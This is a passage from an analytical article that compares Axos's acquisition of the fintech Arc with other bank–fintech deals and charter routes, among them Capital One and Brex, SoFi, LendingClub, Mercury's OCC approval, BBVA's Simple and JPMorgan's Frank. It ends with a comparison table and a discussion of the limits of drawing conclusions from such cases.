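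The costs of Capital One's Brex purchase are easier to find than the benefits. Capital One (2026) reported $96 million of Brex integration expenses for the second quarter. The purchase also reduced its main capital ratio, which compares shareholders' money with risk-weighted assets, by about 0.4 percentage points. Capital One hasn't published Brex's profit, and it includes Brex in a credit card business with $275 billion of loans. Spending on Capital One's cards grew by about 14% over the year to the second quarter, excluding Discover, the card company it bought in 2025. Fairbank attributed the significant majority of the increase to growth from before Capital One added Brex and another corporate card business. After those results, EMARKETER's *Investors question the return on Capital One’s Discover acquisition* argued that Capital One still needed to show that Discover and Brex were accelerating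 its growth.

### Why Brex is a poor guide to Arc

Brex had annualised revenue of about $700 million in August 2025, according to Sacra's *Capital One's $5.15B Brex Acquisition*. That is nearly half the Axos group's revenue in fiscal 2026. A company of that size has its own sales force and brand and might have kept growing under almost any owner, so if Brex does well, it will be hard to tell how much Capital One helped.

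Capital One is also a much larger buyer, with more than 22 times Axos's assets. It spent $96 million on integrating Brex in one quarter, eight times what Walsh expected Arc to add to Axos's costs in a year, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same things. That $96 million would be almost half of Axos's non-interest expense for a quarter.

Brex's price doesn't help value Arc either. Capital One agreed to pay about $206,000 per Brex customer. At that rate, 2,000 Arc customers would be worth over $400 million, which is very hard to reconcile with Axos's balance sheet. Brex's customers include companies with thousands of employees who spend on its cards, while many of Arc's have only a few employees.

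Brex sold for less than half of the $12.3 billion at which investors had valued it in 2021. In *Brex Selling to Capital One for 5.5B Is a Clear Success*, Walker (2026) overstates the price, but argues that valuations that year were absurd and that the sale was a good result. That may be right for the founders and early investors, but it doesn't show whether Capital One made a good purchase.

### Fintechs that got their own charter

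LendingClub and SoFi both bought a small bank. LendingClub arranged personal loans online, and a partner, WebBank, issued them. In February 2020 it agreed to buy Radius, a branchless bank in Boston, for $185 million, and completed the purchase a year later. It could then fund loans with deposits and keep more of the loans, earning interest for years instead of a fee when it sold each one. It lost $187.5 million in 2020 and earned $18.6 million in 2021. The charter contributed, but the pandemic had depressed lending in 2020, so some of the recovery would have happened anyway.

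SoFi, which began with student loans, took longer to get a charter. It applied for an industrial bank charter in 2017 but withdrew the application. In October 2020 the OCC gave it preliminary approval for a new national bank, but SoFi then decided to buy Golden Pacific, a tiny bank in Sacramento, for $22.3 million. It agreed to the deal in March 2021 and completed it in February 2022. SoFi also planned to put $750 million of capital into the bank. By the end of 2024, SoFi had about $26 billion in deposits and had made its first annual profit.

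Both companies were large lenders, so cheap deposits helped them immediately. The app-based bank Varo shows that a charter doesn't make a weak business profitable. It spent about three years and roughly $100 million getting a national charter, opened its bank in 2020, and was still losing money in 2024.

Mercury is the most useful comparison for Arc because it sells a similar product to similar customers. It claims that one in three US startups banks with it, and reports more than 300,000 customers, over $650 million in annualised revenue and four years of profit. It applied to the OCC and the FDIC in December 2025, according to The Paypers' *Mercury receives conditional OCC approval to establish Mercury Bank NA*.

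The OCC gave Mercury preliminary approval on 24 April 2026, on conditions set out in OCC's *Corporate Decision #1372* (2026):

- Mercury must put at least $300 million of capital into the bank, after organising costs, within 12 months.
- For its first three years, the bank's core capital must equal at least 10% of its assets. The initial $300 million could therefore support up to $3 billion of assets, and Mercury would have to add capital to go beyond that.
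- Until the end of those three years, the bank must give 60 days' notice of any significant change to its business plan and wait for the OCC not to object.
- The OCC must clear senior executives and directors before the bank appoints them, until the end of its second year.
- The bank must open within 18 months of the approval, by 24 October 2027, or the approval expires.

Mercury will own its bank's systems, but in the bank's first years it will have less freedom to change its plans than it has now. Its parent is also applying to become a bank holding company, which would put the parent under Federal Reserve supervision. Arc now has the same kinds of supervisors through Axos, but it didn't have to raise bank capital or pass an opening examination.

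Immad Akhund, Mercury's chief executive, said customers had asked for the payment service Zelle, more lending, and payment infrastructure that Mercury controls, none of which it could provide without a charter (Crowdfund Insider's *Mercury Bank Approved for National Bank Charter* (2026)). This is a bit too strong for lending, since Mercury already makes small business loans under state licences, according to the OCC's letter. A charter would mostly let it fund more of them cheaply.

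Crowdfund Insider also wrote as if Mercury already had its charter. In April, Mercury still needed approval from the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and there has been no news since then of its bank opening.

Several other companies are somewhere in the same process:

- **Erebor**, a new bank aimed at technology companies, got preliminary conditional approval on 15 October 2025. It was the first new bank to do so under the current head of the agency, according to the OCC (2025).
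- **Nubank**, a Brazilian digital bank, got the same approval on 29 January 2026 in a letter from the OCC (2026).
- **Augustus**, a German payments startup, had FDIC approval for deposit insurance by early August 2026 but was still meeting the OCC's conditions, as Lucy (2026), in *German payment startup is close to launching US bank*, reports.
- **Revolut**, a British fintech, won approval for a full-service national bank in September. It needs separate permission for four product lines, a condition that advisers called unusual, according to Lucy (2026), in *Revolut wins US charter with limits on four products*.
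- **Mission Lane**, a credit card company, got conditional approval the same month for a bank limited to credit cards. It was the first approval of that kind in two decades (Lucy (2026), in *OCC approves first CEBA credit card bank in 20 years*).

Erebor and Nubank got their first approvals early enough that they may have passed further steps by now.

Regulators now decide on charter applications faster. Mercury waited about four months for its first answer from the OCC. In August the FDIC began giving qualified applicants a contingent decision within 120 days and then a year to organise the bank (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants*). A fintech that applied today could still need well over a year to open.

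Arc would have struggled to wait that long. The OCC bases capital requirements on a bank's business plan, so Arc might have needed much less than $300 million. But it was unprofitable and, according to Garrabrants, short of funding, and it would have had to pay for compliance staff, audits and security tests before its bank could earn anything.

Axos may soon lose its advantage over Mercury, the most popular provider among startups. If Mercury opens its bank by the deadline, Axos has until October 2027 at the latest to offer startups something Mercury can't. Like Axos, Mercury will have to move customers from partner banks to its own bank, but it has far more accounts to move.

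### Fintechs that stay with partner banks

Staying with partner banks takes the least time and capital. Arc changed banks in about eight weeks, without buying a bank or meeting the OCC's requirements. But a fintech that does this has to follow its partners' rules, share the income from its customers' cash and rely on other companies' records.

Fintechs can still grow under these limits. Mercury reached 300,000 customers and four years of profit under them, and Brex grew to $700 million in revenue without owning a bank. So Arc's lack of a charter probably wasn't the main reason it sold.

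Partner banks may lose their most successful fintechs. Ryan (2026), in *Three ways banks can defend themselves against the fintech charter boom*, warns that the new charters create risks for these banks. A bank that loses a customer like Mercury might offer smaller fintechs better terms to replace the deposits. It might instead decide the business isn't worth the trouble, and fintechs without charters would then have fewer banks to choose from.

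### Does a bank's ownership speed a fintech up?

The Next Web called the Arc purchase a bet that a fintech backed by a bank can build faster than either could alone. Brex is some early evidence for this, mainly in funding and sales leads. Simple, a consumer banking app, is an older and less successful example.

The Spanish bank BBVA bought Simple in 2014 for about $117 million. Simple's customers had their accounts at a partner bank, The Bancorp, and BBVA wanted to move those accounts to its own US bank. Customers needed new accounts with new numbers, and the move took years. Meanwhile, BBVA wrote down part of the purchase price. In January 2021 it announced that it would close Simple, and it moved the remaining customers to its main US bank that May.

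By then BBVA had agreed to sell that bank to PNC, which had little use for a second consumer brand. The sale may have settled Simple's fate, but it doesn't explain why BBVA had earlier written Simple down to less than the purchase price.

Simple resembles Arc more than Brex does. Like Arc, it was small and depended on a partner bank, and its buyer could get the deposits only by moving every account. Axos moved the Jenius savers' accounts with few complaints, but Arc's business accounts will be harder to move than those or Simple's.

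JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Frank, which often appears on lists of failed fintech deals, failed because of fraud rather than poor integration. Frank helped students apply for financial aid, and JPMorgan paid $175 million for it in September 2021, hoping to sell bank accounts to its users. Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, had told the bank that it had about 4.25 million customers. It had fewer than 300,000, and she had hired a data scientist to fabricate records for the rest.

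JPMorgan found out when it sent test marketing emails to 400,000 of the supposed customers and only about 28% arrived. It sued Javice in December 2022 and closed the site a few weeks later. A jury convicted her of fraud in March 2025, and a judge sentenced her to just over seven years in prison that September.

Better integration couldn't have saved that deal because most of the customers didn't exist, which better checks before the purchase could have revealed. Nothing suggests that Arc misled Axos, and Arc's business is easier to check than an email list, which has no outside record to compare it with. Stripe, Fifth Third and Pershing hold Arc's customers' money or keep records of it, so Axos could compare Arc's claims with their records.

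| Case | Route | Price | What was gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA and Simple, 2014 | Bank buys fintech | About $117 million | A consumer app and its customers | Slow account moves and a write-down; closed in 2021 |
| Varo, 2020 | New charter | Roughly $100 million spent on the process | Its own national bank | Still losing money in 2024 |
| LendingClub and Radius, 2021 | Fintech buys bank | $185 million | Deposits to fund loans | Profitable in its first year as a bank |
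| JPMorgan Chase and Frank, 2021 | Bank buys fintech | $175 million | Far fewer customers than the seller claimed | Fraud; closed in 2023 |
| SoFi and Golden Pacific, 2022 | Fintech buys bank | $22.3 million, plus capital for the bank | A charter and cheaper funding | About $26 billion in deposits by the end of 2024 |
| Capital One and Brex, 2026 | Bank buys fintech | $5.15 billion announced | Corporate cards, software and staff | Cheaper funding and new sales leads; no separate profit figure |
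| Mercury, 2026 | New charter | At least $300 million in capital required | Its own national bank, if it opens | Preliminary approval in April |
| Axos and Arc, 2026 | Bank buys fintech | Undisclosed | Business banking software, staff and startup customers | No public sign yet of Arc accounts at Axos Bank |

We can't use the wins and losses in this table to estimate what share of such purchases succeed. People remember Brex for its price and Frank for its trial. A bank that bought a small software company would seldom be in the news, whether it quietly made the purchase work or quietly gave up.

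Even a complete list would be hard to interpret. Fintechs that sell to banks may already be in trouble, as Arc seems to have been, so they could do worse than independent rivals even if their new owners helped them. The two groups that bought banks started with an advantage, because only fairly strong companies could raise the capital and satisfy regulators. A fair test would take every purchase above a certain size over a period of years and compare each fintech with a similar one that stayed independent. It would also need a measure of success chosen beforehand. Share prices on the day of the announcement wouldn't be enough, since they reflect only what investors expect.
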